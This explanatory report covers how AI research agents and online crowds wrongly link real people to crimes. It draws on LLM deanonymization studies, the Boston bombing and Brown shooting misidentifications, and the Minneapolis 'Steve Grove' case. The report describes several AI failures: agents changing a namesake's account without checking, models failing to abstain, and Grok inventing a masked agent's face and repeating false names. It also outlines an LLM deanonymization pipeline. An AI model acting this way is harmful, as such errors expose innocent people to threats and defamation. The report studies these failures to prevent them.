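# Preventing AI research agents from wrongly accusing real people

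## What linking a trace to a person involves

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out its own searches and other actions to answer a question. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version that can search the web, fetch a page, or stop. The agent repeatedly searches and fetches pages until it has a pool of documents, then writes a report from them.

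Some users ask these agents about other people. AI people search is already sold to recruiters and sales teams, and *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a test of these products, includes requests such as finding all the co-founders of a company. Other users have a photograph, an anonymous account or a number plate and ask the agent to identify the person connected to it. Answering from public material alone is a form of open-source investigation. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley, treats anything that any member of the public can observe, buy or request as open source. This includes posts, photographs, registers and many court records. If the question concerns a crime or a scandal, a wrong answer links an innocent person to it.

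### From a clue to a name

Suppose a driver scrapes a parked car and leaves, and a doorbell camera records a silver hatchback and half of its number plate. The half plate is a trace, meaning evidence that an unknown person left behind. Forensic scientists use the word similarly. *Science serving justice* quotes a 2021 declaration by their international association that defines traces as "the remnants of past activities". A username or a face in a video can also be a trace.

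Person-linking means concluding that a trace, record or account belongs to a particular named person. Here, that might mean concluding that the driver was the neighbour at number 12, who owns a silver hatchback. If somebody else was driving, the link is a misidentification.

An agent links a trace to a person in steps. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the real people behind online profiles. A language model first summarised a user's posts into a list of stated and inferred facts, such as career history and interests. The agent then searched the web using that summary, listed people who might fit and compared them with the evidence. Finally, it either named one person or abstained, meaning it declined to name anyone because the evidence was too weak.

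In a larger version, the researchers fixed the pool of candidates in advance. A similarity search cut about 89,000 accounts to 100, one model picked the most likely match or none, and a stronger model examined that pair and gave a confidence score. Whoever runs such a system decides how high the score must be before it names someone.

A lead is a possible identification that justifies further checking but not an accusation or an arrest. The half plate is a lead to number 12, a reason to look at the neighbour's bumper. The NYPD, New York City's police department, applies the same rule to face recognition. In its patrol guide, the department tells investigators to treat a possible match as "an investigative lead only" and to develop corroborating information before seeking an arrest.

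Independent corroboration is support from a second source that does not derive from the first. Paint from the damaged car on the neighbour's bumper would qualify, but a message from someone across the road who "heard it was number 12" would not if that person heard it from the camera's owner. OHCHR lists circular reporting, in which sources repeat one another, among the hazards of online material. Agents face the same hazard, since ten pages that give the same name may all repeat one rumour. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that agreement among several sources does not necessarily imply truth.

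### Counting right and wrong names

In a hypothetical test, an agent receives 100 queries, each about a different unknown person. The right person is among the candidates for 75 of them. For the other 25, the right person is missing, perhaps because that person has left nothing on the public web. The agent gives 45 right names and 5 wrong ones, and abstains on the other 50 queries. For simplicity, the example puts all 5 wrong names on queries where the right person is missing.

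| | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person among the candidates | 45 | 0 | 30 | 75 |
| Right person missing | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| All queries | 45 | 5 | 50 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the agent's identifications that are correct. The agent made 50 identifications and got 45 right, so its precision is 90%. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the agent correctly identified. It correctly identified 45 out of 75, so its recall is 60%. The base rate is how often the person sought is among the candidates, before anyone weighs the evidence. Here it is 75 in 100.

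Low precision harms the people wrongly named, whereas low recall disappoints the person who asked. The agent abstained 50 times. In 30 of those cases a correct answer existed, and in the other 20 abstaining was the only correct response. An agent that never abstained would have named at least 25 wrong people in this batch, however well it compared the candidates. Raising the confidence score required to give a name usually improves precision and lowers recall.

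The base rate matters as much as the agent's skill. If only 25 of the 100 people were among the candidates and the agent behaved as before, it would give 15 right names and 15 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 50%. Lermen and colleagues included every person sought among the candidates in most of their tests, which they describe as a best case. The owner of the doorbell camera can't be sure the driver is among the candidates, since the driver may not live on the street.

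Language models have a poor record of abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions without a proper answer, counts a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know" or points out what is wrong with the question. *EARS* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, reports in its summary of the results that even strong reasoning models frequently answered when they should have abstained. The test is older than current models, and more recent experiments show an improvement that depends heavily on what the agent can see.

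### Four kinds of error

False accusations arise in different ways, though they tend to look alike to an outsider, and a check that catches one kind of error can miss another.

The simplest error is to choose the wrong candidate. Suppose the residents of numbers 12 and 14 both own silver hatchbacks, and the agent picks the resident of 12 when the driver lives at 14. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) found a similar pattern when a language model named the speakers in transcripts of public meetings. The researchers compared its answers with a human coder's for 1,300 speakers. Where the two names clearly conflicted, the model had usually given a real speaker's name to the wrong stretch of speech, and it seldom invented one. These mistakes are easy to overlook because the name does appear in the record.

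The right person may also be missing from the list of candidates. If the driver was a visitor from another town, comparing the street's residents more carefully only turns up the innocent person who fits best. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, created this situation in a simulated shop by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code as the customer making a request. The agent's lookup tool returned only the first match. When the namesake came first, 13 AI models changed the namesake's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whose account it was; they never did so when the real requester came first. Two of the newest models still made the mistake in about one conversation in five.

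Those agents were handling orders for fictional customers, and nobody had asked them to investigate anyone. The same mechanism applies to investigations, though, because nothing in the tool's reply showed that a person was missing. When Zhao and colleagues had the tool return both customers, wrong changes made without asking a question fell by a factor of eight to ten. In a separate set of tasks, the tool showed one record but reported that two matched. Of 36 earlier models, 23 went ahead with the record shown in more than half of their runs. The newest models opened the second record every time and then took no action. Better models are more careful when something signals that a second person exists, but without a signal they have no reason to check.

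Human witnesses also sometimes pick someone from a lineup that doesn't include the culprit. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, showed staged thefts to 1,584 students and asked them to find the thief in a lineup of photographs. When the thief was in the lineup, the students picked the right person 59.0% of the time on average. When the thief was absent, they still picked somebody 29.9% of the time, although they had been warned that the thief might not be there.

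Conflation merges facts about two people, often with the same name, into one description. Suppose the neighbour at number 12 shares a name with a man who lost his licence for drink-driving, and the agent reports that the neighbour has a driving ban. A reader who follows the links will find a real page supporting every sentence, and will catch the error only by checking whether all the pages describe the same person. Agents seem to be weak at this check. Zhao and colleagues cite a test called DiscoBench, in which search agents tended to notice factual inaccuracies more easily than names that could refer to several people or things.

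The last kind of error is an invented accusation about a correctly identified person. The neighbour did scrape the car, but the agent adds, without a source, that the neighbour was drunk. Researchers use the word hallucination for false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. Little is known about how often agents produce them in this kind of work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system. The rate was 4%, under conditions that the reviewers call favourable and impossible to reproduce.

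### Identifying, accusing and publishing

Naming the driver is one step. Claiming that the driver knew about the damage and left on purpose is a second, and posting that claim in the street's chat group or sending it to the police is a third.

Forensic scientists separate identification from accusation by sorting claims into levels. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* gives three examples: a claim about the source of a trace (blood at a crime scene came from the defendant), a claim about an activity (the defendant hit the victim), and a claim about an offence (the defendant is guilty). Evidence for the first can leave the other two unresolved. In *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall (2026) ask readers to imagine that their own DNA is found on a knife handle after a stabbing. It may have got there because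 they shook hands with the attacker, in which case the DNA would be correctly identified as theirs but accusing them of the stabbing would be wrong. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* explains that forensic scientists offer no opinion on guilt, which is a matter for the court.

Police rules on face recognition make a similar distinction. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center, which runs face searches for other agencies, tells them that a result is not a positive identification and that further investigation must establish any involvement in the case. Police do not always meet this standard. In January 2025 the trade publication Biometric Update reported on a *Washington Post* investigation of 23 police departments with detailed records. Fifteen of them had arrested people based on an AI match, with no independent evidence connecting those people to the crime.

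OHCHR's separate chapter on reporting requires investigators to include information that points away from guilt and to distinguish their own judgement from what is on the public record. A research agent can search and write its report in a single run without pausing, and if it also has access to email or a web form, it can send the report to a newspaper or a police force.

Each step can nevertheless have its own stopping point. The agent can decline to name anyone. It can report that an account probably belongs to a certain person without saying anything about wrongdoing. Its operator can withhold the tools for sending and posting, so that an accusation stays in a draft until a person has checked it. A wrong name in an unsent draft does far less harm than the same name sent to the police. Palmieri and colleagues found many studies of how AI systems collect and analyse public information,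 but few of the later stages, verification and reporting. They recommend leaving those stages to human analysts for now.

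## Online crowds after the Boston bombing and the Brown University shooting

Internet users were naming suspects long before AI agents could. In April 2013, after two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, thousands of amateurs searched photographs for the bombers, and many settled on a missing student who had nothing to do with the attack. In December 2025, after a shooting at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, an online crowd accused another innocent student, but a post on Reddit also led police to the gunman. Reddit, a discussion site made up of volunteer-moderated forums called subreddits, played a part in both cases.

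### The photographs and the "Bag Men"

The bombs went off on Monday 15 April 2013. On Tuesday a Reddit user opened r/findbostonbombers, a forum for pooling evidence, and by Wednesday more than 3,000 people had joined. KNAU (2013), a public radio station, described hundreds of amateurs poring over images from the scene. In *When crowdsourcing goes wrong*, Hern (2013) compared the hunt to a "racist Where's Wally" in which users profiled scores of innocent people.

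Amateurs circulated pictures of Salaheddin Barhoum, 16, and Yassine Zaimi, 24, who had stood near the finish line. On 18 April the *New York Post* filled its front page with a photograph of the two under the headline "Bag Men". A smaller line read "Feds seek these two pictured at Boston Marathon".

Zaimi and Barhoum had each gone voluntarily to a local police station hours before the paper came out, according to court documents cited in ABA Journal's *NY Post settles defamation suit over 'Bag Men' headline*. Officers interviewed them, told them they were not suspects and let them go. Zaimi heard about the front page when he got to work and learned that his manager had called the FBI. Barhoum came home from a track meet to find a crowd of reporters interviewing his parents.

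They sued the newspaper that June for libel (publishing a damaging falsehood), negligent infliction of emotional distress and invasion of privacy, according to WBUR's *Mass. Residents Sue NY Post Over Marathon Bombing Coverage* (2013). The *Post* said it had relied on an email from a law enforcement source, WBUR's *New York Post Wants Judge To Dismiss Libel Lawsuit From 'Bag Men'* (2014) reported. It also stressed that it had neither named the two nor called them suspects, according to Fox Business' *Settlement reached in lawsuit filed against New York Post*. Media lawyers told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the paper could escape liability if it showed it had made no provably false statement. But the judge refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides settled on undisclosed terms.

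The *Post* left readers to infer the accusation from a picture and a headline. A research agent's report can have the same effect if it puts a person's name next to a description of a crime, even if it never uses the word "suspect".

### How Sunil Tripathi's name spread

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown undergraduate, had been missing since 16 March. His family was searching for him through a Facebook page and a YouTube video, so pictures of him were easy to find.

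At 5 p.m. on 18 April the FBI published photographs of two suspects. That evening a Reddit user suggested that one of them, a young man in a white hat, looked like Tripathi. Others set the grainy pictures side by side and linked to an ABC News report about his disappearance. One thread, quoted in Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* (2013), was titled "Is missing student Sunil Tripathi Marathon Bomber #2?" A Twitter user who said she had gone to school with him also thought she saw a likeness.

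That was the entire case, according to Angry Asian Man's *Sunil Tripathi is still missing. And is not a bombing suspect* (2013), a blog post from the next day. Some people in the thread objected. One group pointed out that Tripathi was six feet tall, and Nextgov quotes a user who wrote "Leave the missing guy alone". The forum had a rule against naming suspects without evidence, but its moderators left the post up.

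At about 11 p.m. the real bombers shot and killed a police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a chase began. Reddit users listened to the police scanner and typed out what they heard. Around 2:45 a.m. on 19 April, a Reddit user reposted a tweet claiming that Boston police had identified the suspects as "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi.

The tweet was false on both counts. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that an officer had spelled out the surname Mulugeta, "M as in Mike", in connection with something else, and somebody had turned the spelling aid into a first name. Nobody on the scanner had mentioned Tripathi.

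People following along, though, thought the police had just confirmed Reddit's guess. A BuzzFeed reporter repeated the claim from a personal Twitter account, and other journalists tweeted it too. *It Wasn't Sunil Tripathi* (Madrigal, 2013) estimated that the false names reached hundreds of thousands of people within a few hours.

Reporters from outlets including AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters called Sunil Tripathi's family through the night. His sister Sangeeta missed 58 calls between 3 and 4 a.m. Their mother kept wanting to answer in case one was from Sunil. A reporter from the news site Talking Points Memo left a voicemail that presented the scanner rumour as fact. Television crews went to the family's home in Boston, and the abuse on Facebook became so bad that the family took down the page they were using to look for him.

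Later that morning the FBI named the bombers as Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. The Tripathis put their page back up, then returned every journalist's call to say that they were still searching. On 23 April Tripathi's body was found in Providence. He had died by suicide on 16 March, a month before the bombing. Reddit apologised to the family. According to Nieman Lab, Reddit's general manager apologised for a "witch hunt".

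The false name may also have hindered the search for the bombers. Daily Kos' *Dzhokhar Tsarnaev*, a blog post that relies on other people's accounts, mentions a woman who thought she recognised one of the real bombers in the FBI's pictures. She assumed she was mistaken because she had already heard that the man was Tripathi. The anecdote is thinly sourced, but the risk is plausible because people who think a suspect has already been identified have little reason to call a tip line.

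### Wrong names in Providence

On the afternoon of Saturday 13 December 2025, a masked gunman killed two students at Brown and wounded nine other people. Police in Providence twice detained the wrong person. Professionals had focused on an innocent man before, notably the security guard Richard Jewell after the 1996 Atlanta Olympics bombing.

The first was a maintenance worker, whom officers took into custody that evening. Within minutes, an officer told colleagues to assume the worker was not the gunman and to search again, according to police audio described by Newsday. On Sunday morning, police and FBI agents detained a 24-year-old man from Wisconsin at a hotel about 20 miles away. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the police chief said police were seeking nobody else. The chief also said they were confident that the detained man was the gunman, according to the Washington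 Examiner's *Person of interest in Brown University shooting that killed two identified*. The city lifted its order to stay indoors.

Late that night, the mayor acknowledged that they had the wrong person (WSHU, 2025). Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, said the evidence "now points in a different direction" (Bloomberg, *Mass Shooter Manhunt at Brown Resets After Detainee Release*, 2025). According to a Brown University public safety notice, Neronha saw "no basis" for considering the detainee a person of interest.

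By then the media had reported the man's name. Social media users spread his picture, but the news agency AFP (2025) found many posts showing a different man with the same name. The mistaken detention had therefore exposed two innocent people.

On Monday 15 December, with no suspect in custody, police released more footage of the gunman, whose mask hid much of his face. An anonymous account on X put the footage beside photographs of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown. The account's posts drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to PolitiFact's *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025). Other users claimed that Kharbouch's walk matched the gunman's, and some falsely said that police had named him. Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025) reported that a prominent venture capitalist called the student "very likely" the shooter. AFP lists a billionaire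 investor, a podcaster and a US assistant attorney general among those who spread the story.

Then users noticed that Brown's web pages mentioning Kharbouch had disappeared, and several large accounts treated this as a sign of a cover-up. Cercone could not establish when the pages came down. Brown called such removals a safety measure. Muslim Advocates (2025), whose lawyers represented Kharbouch, published a statement describing them as a standard precaution for anyone who has been doxxed (had their personal details spread by strangers to expose them). If Brown removed the pages because of the accusation, those accounts were treating a result of the accusation as evidence for it.

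Neronha tried to stop the rumour on 16 December. Without naming anyone, he told reporters that web pages come down for many reasons and that police would say so if they were looking for that person. A member of a local agency on the case later told AFP that Kharbouch had never been a person of interest, although Kharbouch's lawyers said they had answered the authorities' questions about the student's whereabouts. The posts continued, along with what Kharbouch called "non-stop death threats". Officials also warned that AI-enhanced versions of the police images could lead to more misidentifications.

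### The tip that found the gunman

On the same Monday that the anonymous account accused Kharbouch, a man known publicly only as John posted on Reddit's Providence forum. He had run into the gunman several times before the shooting, first in a bathroom and later on nearby streets, and had found his behaviour odd. John recognised him when police published their images. In his post, quoted in WUNC's *A Reddit post helped find MIT and Brown shooting suspect* (2025), he told police to look for "a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental" and said the car had been behind the Rhode Island Historical Society on Cooke Street.

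Other users urged him to tell the FBI, and he said that he had, according to Fortune (2025). The police report published by the City of Providence (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which an anonymous source told the tip centre about the post on 16 December. The centre used an FBI-managed system that logged each tip, assigned it to a team and recorded what the team found.

Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* reported that investigators went back to their surveillance video and found a grey-blue Nissan sedan. They also found footage of the gunman interacting with another man. On Wednesday they released a picture of the second man and asked the public to identify him, according to WBUR (2025). The man was John, who walked up to officers hours later and told them what he had seen.

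Police could now search for a particular car. *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Providence's licence-plate cameras had recorded it at least 14 times, beginning nearly two weeks before the shooting. According to an independent review of the city's response, summarised in Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026), the cameras helped detectives narrow thousands of possible vehicles to two. The rental led them to Claudio Neves Valente, a 48-year-old Portuguese national. On 18 December a state court issued a warrant charging him with two counts of murder (City of Providence, *Mayor Brett Smiley, law enforcement partners announce death of suspect*, 2025), and that evening police found him dead in New Hampshire. A search of Brown's current students could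 not have found him, because he had spent three semesters there as a graduate student and gone on leave in 2001 (Brown University, 2025).

John started from police images similar to those Kharbouch's accusers used, but he had met the gunman and could add details the images did not show. He reported a car, a state and a street, which police could check against video. If he had been wrong, they would probably have found no such car, or found its driver and ruled that person out. The accusers added a name based on a resemblance that one person might see and another might not, and their mistake harmed Kharbouch as soon as they posted it.

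John's post was still only a lead. A masked man is easy to misidentify, and if John had been wrong, he would have directed police and the forum's readers to a stranger's car. But he did not name the driver, and police did not publish a name until they had traced the rental.

Reddit users had similarly been good at reporting events after the Boston bombing but bad at identifying who was responsible. Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photojournalist, told CJR that their scanner transcripts had helped him photograph the FBI carrying out a search warrant. He also posted advice to them on journalistic ethics, and his list of things not to share included "Names of suspects, victims, people who were just in the area."

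### Why crowds settle on the wrong person

A resemblance is weak evidence when many people could have been the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that one man in a thousand could pass for the man in a blurred photograph. In a region with 300,000 men of roughly the right age, about 300 could pass. A man picked out by resemblance alone has about a 1 in 300 chance of being the culprit, even if the culprit lives in the region.

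The crowds added details about each person's life, which made the match feel stronger. Tripathi was missing, and Kharbouch was an activist. Those facts would strengthen the case only if they were much more common among killers than among innocent people who looked similar, and nobody gave a reason to think so. They mainly explain why the crowds noticed these two people, since Tripathi had been in the news and Kharbouch had a public profile at Brown. Neither crowd had the real culprit among its candidates.

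Comparing two photographs in one image also leaves out the evidence against a match. *Disinformation by Design* (Krafft and Donovan, 2020) uses the term "evidence collages" for images that gather the supporting evidence for a claim in one place. Someone who saw only the side-by-side pictures of Tripathi and the bomber would not have seen the comment about his height.

Both accusations could be traced to somebody's opinion of a photograph, but repetition made them look like findings. Tripathi's name had not come from the police scanner, though the tweet about the scanner seemed to be a second source, independent of the photographs. His name was already circulating on Reddit, and the tweet most likely repeated that rumour and attributed it to the police. Each journalist who passed it on seemed to add another source. In Providence, a conservative commentator wrote that, according to a source,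 police were looking into the student whose pages had vanished, which made an online rumour look like a leak.

People who guessed wrong faced few consequences. After police identified Neves Valente, the account that had first posted Kharbouch's picture wrote "I never said it was you", adding that it had only said the student fitted the description. DiResta writes in *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine* that some accusers quietly deleted their posts and others carried on as though nothing had happened. A correct guess could bring fame and money. The FBI had offered a $50,000 reward, and Providence's mayor asked it to give John the full amount. The *New York Post* did have to defend and settle a lawsuit over its front page, but someone suing an anonymous account must first find out who runs it.

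Nobody in either crowd was responsible for trying to disprove the match. People raised good objections to the Tripathi theory, but nobody had to answer them before the name spread further. His family couldn't refute the theory because they didn't know where he was. Barhoum and Zaimi were easier to clear. A visit to a police station was enough, but the *Post* published anyway.

The police in Providence also made mistakes, and the independent review found that one credible but unproductive lead had taken up a substantial amount of attention. But the police had people responsible for checking. A team had to report back on every tip, and the man from Wisconsin was released within a day because the evidence did not support holding him. His name had reached the media before the checking was finished, so his release did not spare him the publicity.

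Moderators can do some of the same work online. O'Brien found few harmful accusations on Reddit's Providence forum in 2025. Its chief moderator remembered the Boston case and said the forum was wary of witch hunts. The Boston forum also had a rule against naming suspects, so enforcement may explain the difference, although one forum is slim evidence for that. Accusations that moderators keep off Reddit can still appear on X, as they did after the Brown shooting.

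### Why crowds have no known error rate

No reliable figure exists for how often online crowds name the right person, though one could serve as a benchmark for AI agents. O'Brien quotes Liza Potts, a professor who studied the online response to the Boston bombing, as saying that Reddit "seems to be getting it right more than not". Potts was comparing social media sites and giving an impression that was not based on a count.

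Calculating a crowd's precision would require a list of every name it proposed. In Boston there were scores of names, spread over several sites, and in Providence accusers deleted some of their posts. It is also hard to decide what counts as an identification. An accusation repeated by a thousand accounts could be counted once or a thousand times, and whoever runs the account that said Kharbouch "fit the description" now denies having identified anyone.

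Someone would then have to establish which names were right. Police solved both of these cases within a week, but when a case stays open, a false accusation may never be refuted. The cases people remember are also a skewed sample. John's tip became famous because it worked, and the Tripathi accusation because it went badly wrong. A wrong name that people drop after an afternoon leaves little for a researcher to find.

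Tip lines keep better records. By the fourth day in Providence, police had received more than 200 tips that they considered credible, according to Lavin (2025). One tip led them to the car. These figures don't show how often the public accuses the right person, because a tip may be a doorbell video or a sighting that names nobody.

The staged-theft experiment with photographic lineups could produce error rates because the researchers knew who the thief was and recorded every answer, including refusals to choose. Nobody records the people who looked at the pictures of Tripathi, weren't sure and wrote nothing. A crowd's abstention rate is therefore unknown, as is its error rate, so an AI agent's measured error rate can't be compared with one for online sleuths.

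## Chatbots and the wrong Steve Grove in Minneapolis

The crowds in Boston and Providence compared real photographs, but in Minneapolis in January 2026, people shared a partly chatbot-generated picture as evidence.

On the morning of 7 January, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent wore a mask and federal officials did not name him. By that night social media users were sharing a fake picture of his unmasked face and wrongly naming him as Steve Grove.

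### Where the face came from

Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, answers questions inside X and can edit pictures that users post, sharing the results in public replies. After the shooting, people uploaded stills of the agent from one bystander's video, in which he keeps his face covered, and asked Grok to remove his mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Grok produced fake pictures, filling in the part of his face that the mask had hidden.

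Brumfiel (2026), in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, a report for the radio network NPR, judged that the widely shared face probably came from one of these requests. Nobody has established which account posted it first. One Facebook post showed the face above the agent's real tactical gear, and readers had no obvious way to tell that the face was invented. The post asked them to help identify the man and call the Minneapolis police.

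People call this kind of editing "enhancement", which is accurate when the camera recorded some of the missing detail. Software can then recover it by brightening a dark photograph or combining several blurred frames. The agent's mask blocked the light from his mouth and jaw, so the video contains no record of their shape. An image generator fills that gap with whatever would look natural, based on the visible parts of the picture and the many faces in its training data. The resulting face can look convincing, but it isn't any particular person's.

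Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley who analyses digital images, told Brumfiel that AI enhancement has "a tendency to hallucinate facial details". He said the enhanced picture may be clear but still "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification", meaning it is useless for recognising a person by their physical features.

Inventing a masked agent's jaw can do more harm than leaving it covered. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 men have the right build, eyes and forehead to be the agent, and that a generator draws a jaw that only 10 of them share. The drawing depends on chance and on features that all 1,000 share, so the agent is no more likely than the others to be among those 10. Anyone who searches for the finished face will concentrate on the 10, and the shorter list will make the search feel more precise, even though there is a 99% chance that it excludes the right man.

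Some of the fakes should have made people suspicious. In one version the man was smiling, which a video of a masked man can't show. Asking for several versions and comparing the jaws would be a slightly better test, because any difference would show that the jaw was made up. Matching jaws would still prove little, since the same generator may well draw similar faces from similar pictures.

### Where the name came from

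Nobody knows who first attached the name Steve Grove to the picture, and none of the published fact-checks shows Grok supplying the name. Thompson (2026), in the Lead Stories article *Fact Check*, traced it to a Facebook post of 7 January that paired it with the fake face and urged readers to demand Grove's prosecution. Thompson could not find out how the poster, or anyone else, had arrived at the name.

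The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta thinks users probably ran the invented face through a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online, and that the search returned a photograph of somebody called Steve Grove (Hillis, 2026, *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals*). These tools rank pictures by similarity, as police face recognition systems do, and can return a closest match even when the face belongs to no one.

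Tuquero noticed that a real Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, looks like the man in the fake pictures. The resemblance supports this theory because we would expect it if a search for similar faces had found him. But the name may have come first, from a guess or a joke, and people looking for a Steve Grove may then have settled on one who resembled the picture. Nobody has published a search result that would show which happened.

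The Missouri shop owner woke up on Thursday to find his Facebook pages full of accusations. He and his family received threats. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal, so he lost one place where he could have denied the story. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, did not work for ICE, never called himself Steve and had 20 inches of hair. He had served in the Army National Guard for 23 years. To someone who already believed the accusation, a gun dealer with a military past might have seemed likely to be an armed federal agent, but many American men fit that description.

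The other target was Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, the state's largest newspaper. One post proposed finding his address and promised "We will be his nightmare!" Thousands more posts followed. The shop owner resembled the picture but lived in another state, while the publisher lived in the right state but otherwise matched the rumour only in name. Together they matched every part of the story, so a reader who didn't ask which Steve Grove was meant could easily believe that one man fitted all the details.

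The newspaper announced on 8 January that the agent had no known affiliation with it, and blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". The fact-checks contain no evidence of coordination, and the claim could have spread without it, since the false names in Boston spread just as quickly through people who believed them. Some users then accused the paper of hiding the truth to protect its publisher. An X account with more than 155,000 followers claimed that Grove and the paper shared responsibility for the shooting.

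### How reporters identified Jonathan Ross

That same Thursday, the newspaper under attack became the first to publish the right name. The *Minnesota Star Tribune*'s *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis* (2026) named him as Jonathan Ross, a 43-year-old ICE officer. Its reporters did not need to see under the mask. They connected Ross to the shooting through an earlier incident, and other newsrooms followed much the same route:

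1. **The agent who shot Good had previously been dragged by a car.** Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes ICE, announced this a few hours after the shooting. NPR's *What we know one day after the killing of Renee Good* (2026) quotes Noem as saying that a driver had dragged "the very same officer" in June. Noem gave neither his name nor an exact location.
2. **A federal case matched that description.** On 17 June 2025, in the Minneapolis suburb of Bloomington, Roberto Carlos Munoz-Guatemala drove off while an officer's arm was caught in the car. The officer needed 20 stitches in one arm and 13 in the other hand, according to *Convicted Sex Offender Illegally Present in the Country Assaults Federal Officer*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office in Minnesota. Prosecutors announced Munoz-Guatemala's conviction that December in *Jury Finds Convicted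 Sex Offender Guilty of Assaulting a Federal Officer* (2025). Neither release names the officer.
3. **This was the case Noem meant.** Reporters asked the Department of Homeland Security, which confirmed it to several newsrooms.
4. **The injured officer in the case was Ross.** His name does not appear in the 13-page indictment. The *Star Tribune*'s reporters found it in photo exhibits from the hospital, the witness list and the jury instructions.

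A research agent could find most of this on the open web, but it could go wrong at two points. First, it might find a press release about an officer dragged by a car in June and assume that this was the incident Noem had mentioned. Reporters asked the department instead. Second, court files name many people. WBUR's *Court records unpack background of Jonathan Ross* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes an FBI agent who stood beside Ross with a gun drawn during the Bloomington arrest. A careless reader of the file could have accused the FBI agent, but the jury's finding, which the story quotes, names Ross as the officer the driver assaulted.

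The agreement among newsrooms was weaker evidence than it looked. NPR, the Associated Press and others all relied on Noem's description and the same court case, so if Noem had confused two officers, they could all have repeated the error. MinnPost's *Did Kristi Noem’s comments after an ICE agent killed a Minneapolis woman* (2026) confirms that officials' remarks led reporters to that court case. A law enforcement source also told the *Star Tribune* that Ross was the shooter. If the source knew this first-hand, it was independent corroboration, but readers cannot check because the source is anonymous.

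Officials were well placed to know who the agent was because the department employed him, and it had no obvious reason to direct suspicion at one of its other officers. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, refused to confirm his name, citing his and his family's safety, and told the *Star Tribune* to delete its article. But her department had supplied the details that made the identification possible.

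Reporters also looked at pictures, but only after they had a name. The Intercept's *ICE Agent Who Shot Renee Nicole Good Identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026) describes a photograph captioned "Jon Ross in Iraq" on the Facebook page of a man whom public records list as Ross's father. The man pictured closely resembled the agent in the videos, and the caption fits Ross's court testimony that he served in Iraq. The Intercept also noted a beige Chevrolet Tahoe in footage of the Bloomington arrest and a vehicle of the same make and model near Good's car, but this is weak evidence because Tahoes are common.

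The resemblance was stronger evidence here than it had been for Sunil Tripathi or the Missouri shop owner. A search of a large population for a likeness will find many innocent men who look similar. In this case, court records had already pointed to a single man, and if he had been innocent, he probably would not have looked like the agent. If the photograph had shown someone much taller or of a different build, the reporters would have had good reason to hold the story.

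Even a correct name can be attributed to the wrong source. Hillis's fact-check names Ross correctly but reports that McLaughlin confirmed his identity. The Associated Press reported that she declined to. She described the unnamed agent's career, which Hillis most likely took as confirmation of the name. A research agent that cited Hillis on this point would give its reader a working link to a false claim. Minnesota did not officially have the name for some time, according to News From The States. By October 2026, though, news organisations were identifying Ross as the shooter without qualification, as Wild and Riess (2026) did in *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials*, a CNN report on two lawsuits over Good's death.

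The *Star Tribune* treated publication as a separate decision and explained it to readers. Ross was a government employee at the centre of a major federal investigation. Minnesota law would typically have required agencies to release his name if he had worked for the state or a city, but it does not cover federal agents. The paper reported that Ross had fired the shots but did not say he had committed a crime. Federal officials said he had acted in self-defence. Some experts the paper interviewed thought he might have had reason to fear for his life, while others called it a bad shooting.

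### Two names from fake news outlets

Grok had helped to misidentify people before, using only text. In September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university in Utah. An X account posing as a news outlet named Michael Mallinson, a retired banker in Toronto, as the killer. He had nothing to do with the shooting, but Grok repeated his name to users. Prosecutors later charged a Utah man, Tyler Robinson, with the murder.

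Three months later, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander named Ahmed al-Ahmed took a gun away from one of them. A web page made to look like a news report credited the rescue to an "Edward Crabtree". Grok relied on the page and told users that Crabtree was the rescuer. Although this error gave someone false credit rather than accusing him, an agent that trusts such a page might also trust a fake report that names someone as a killer.

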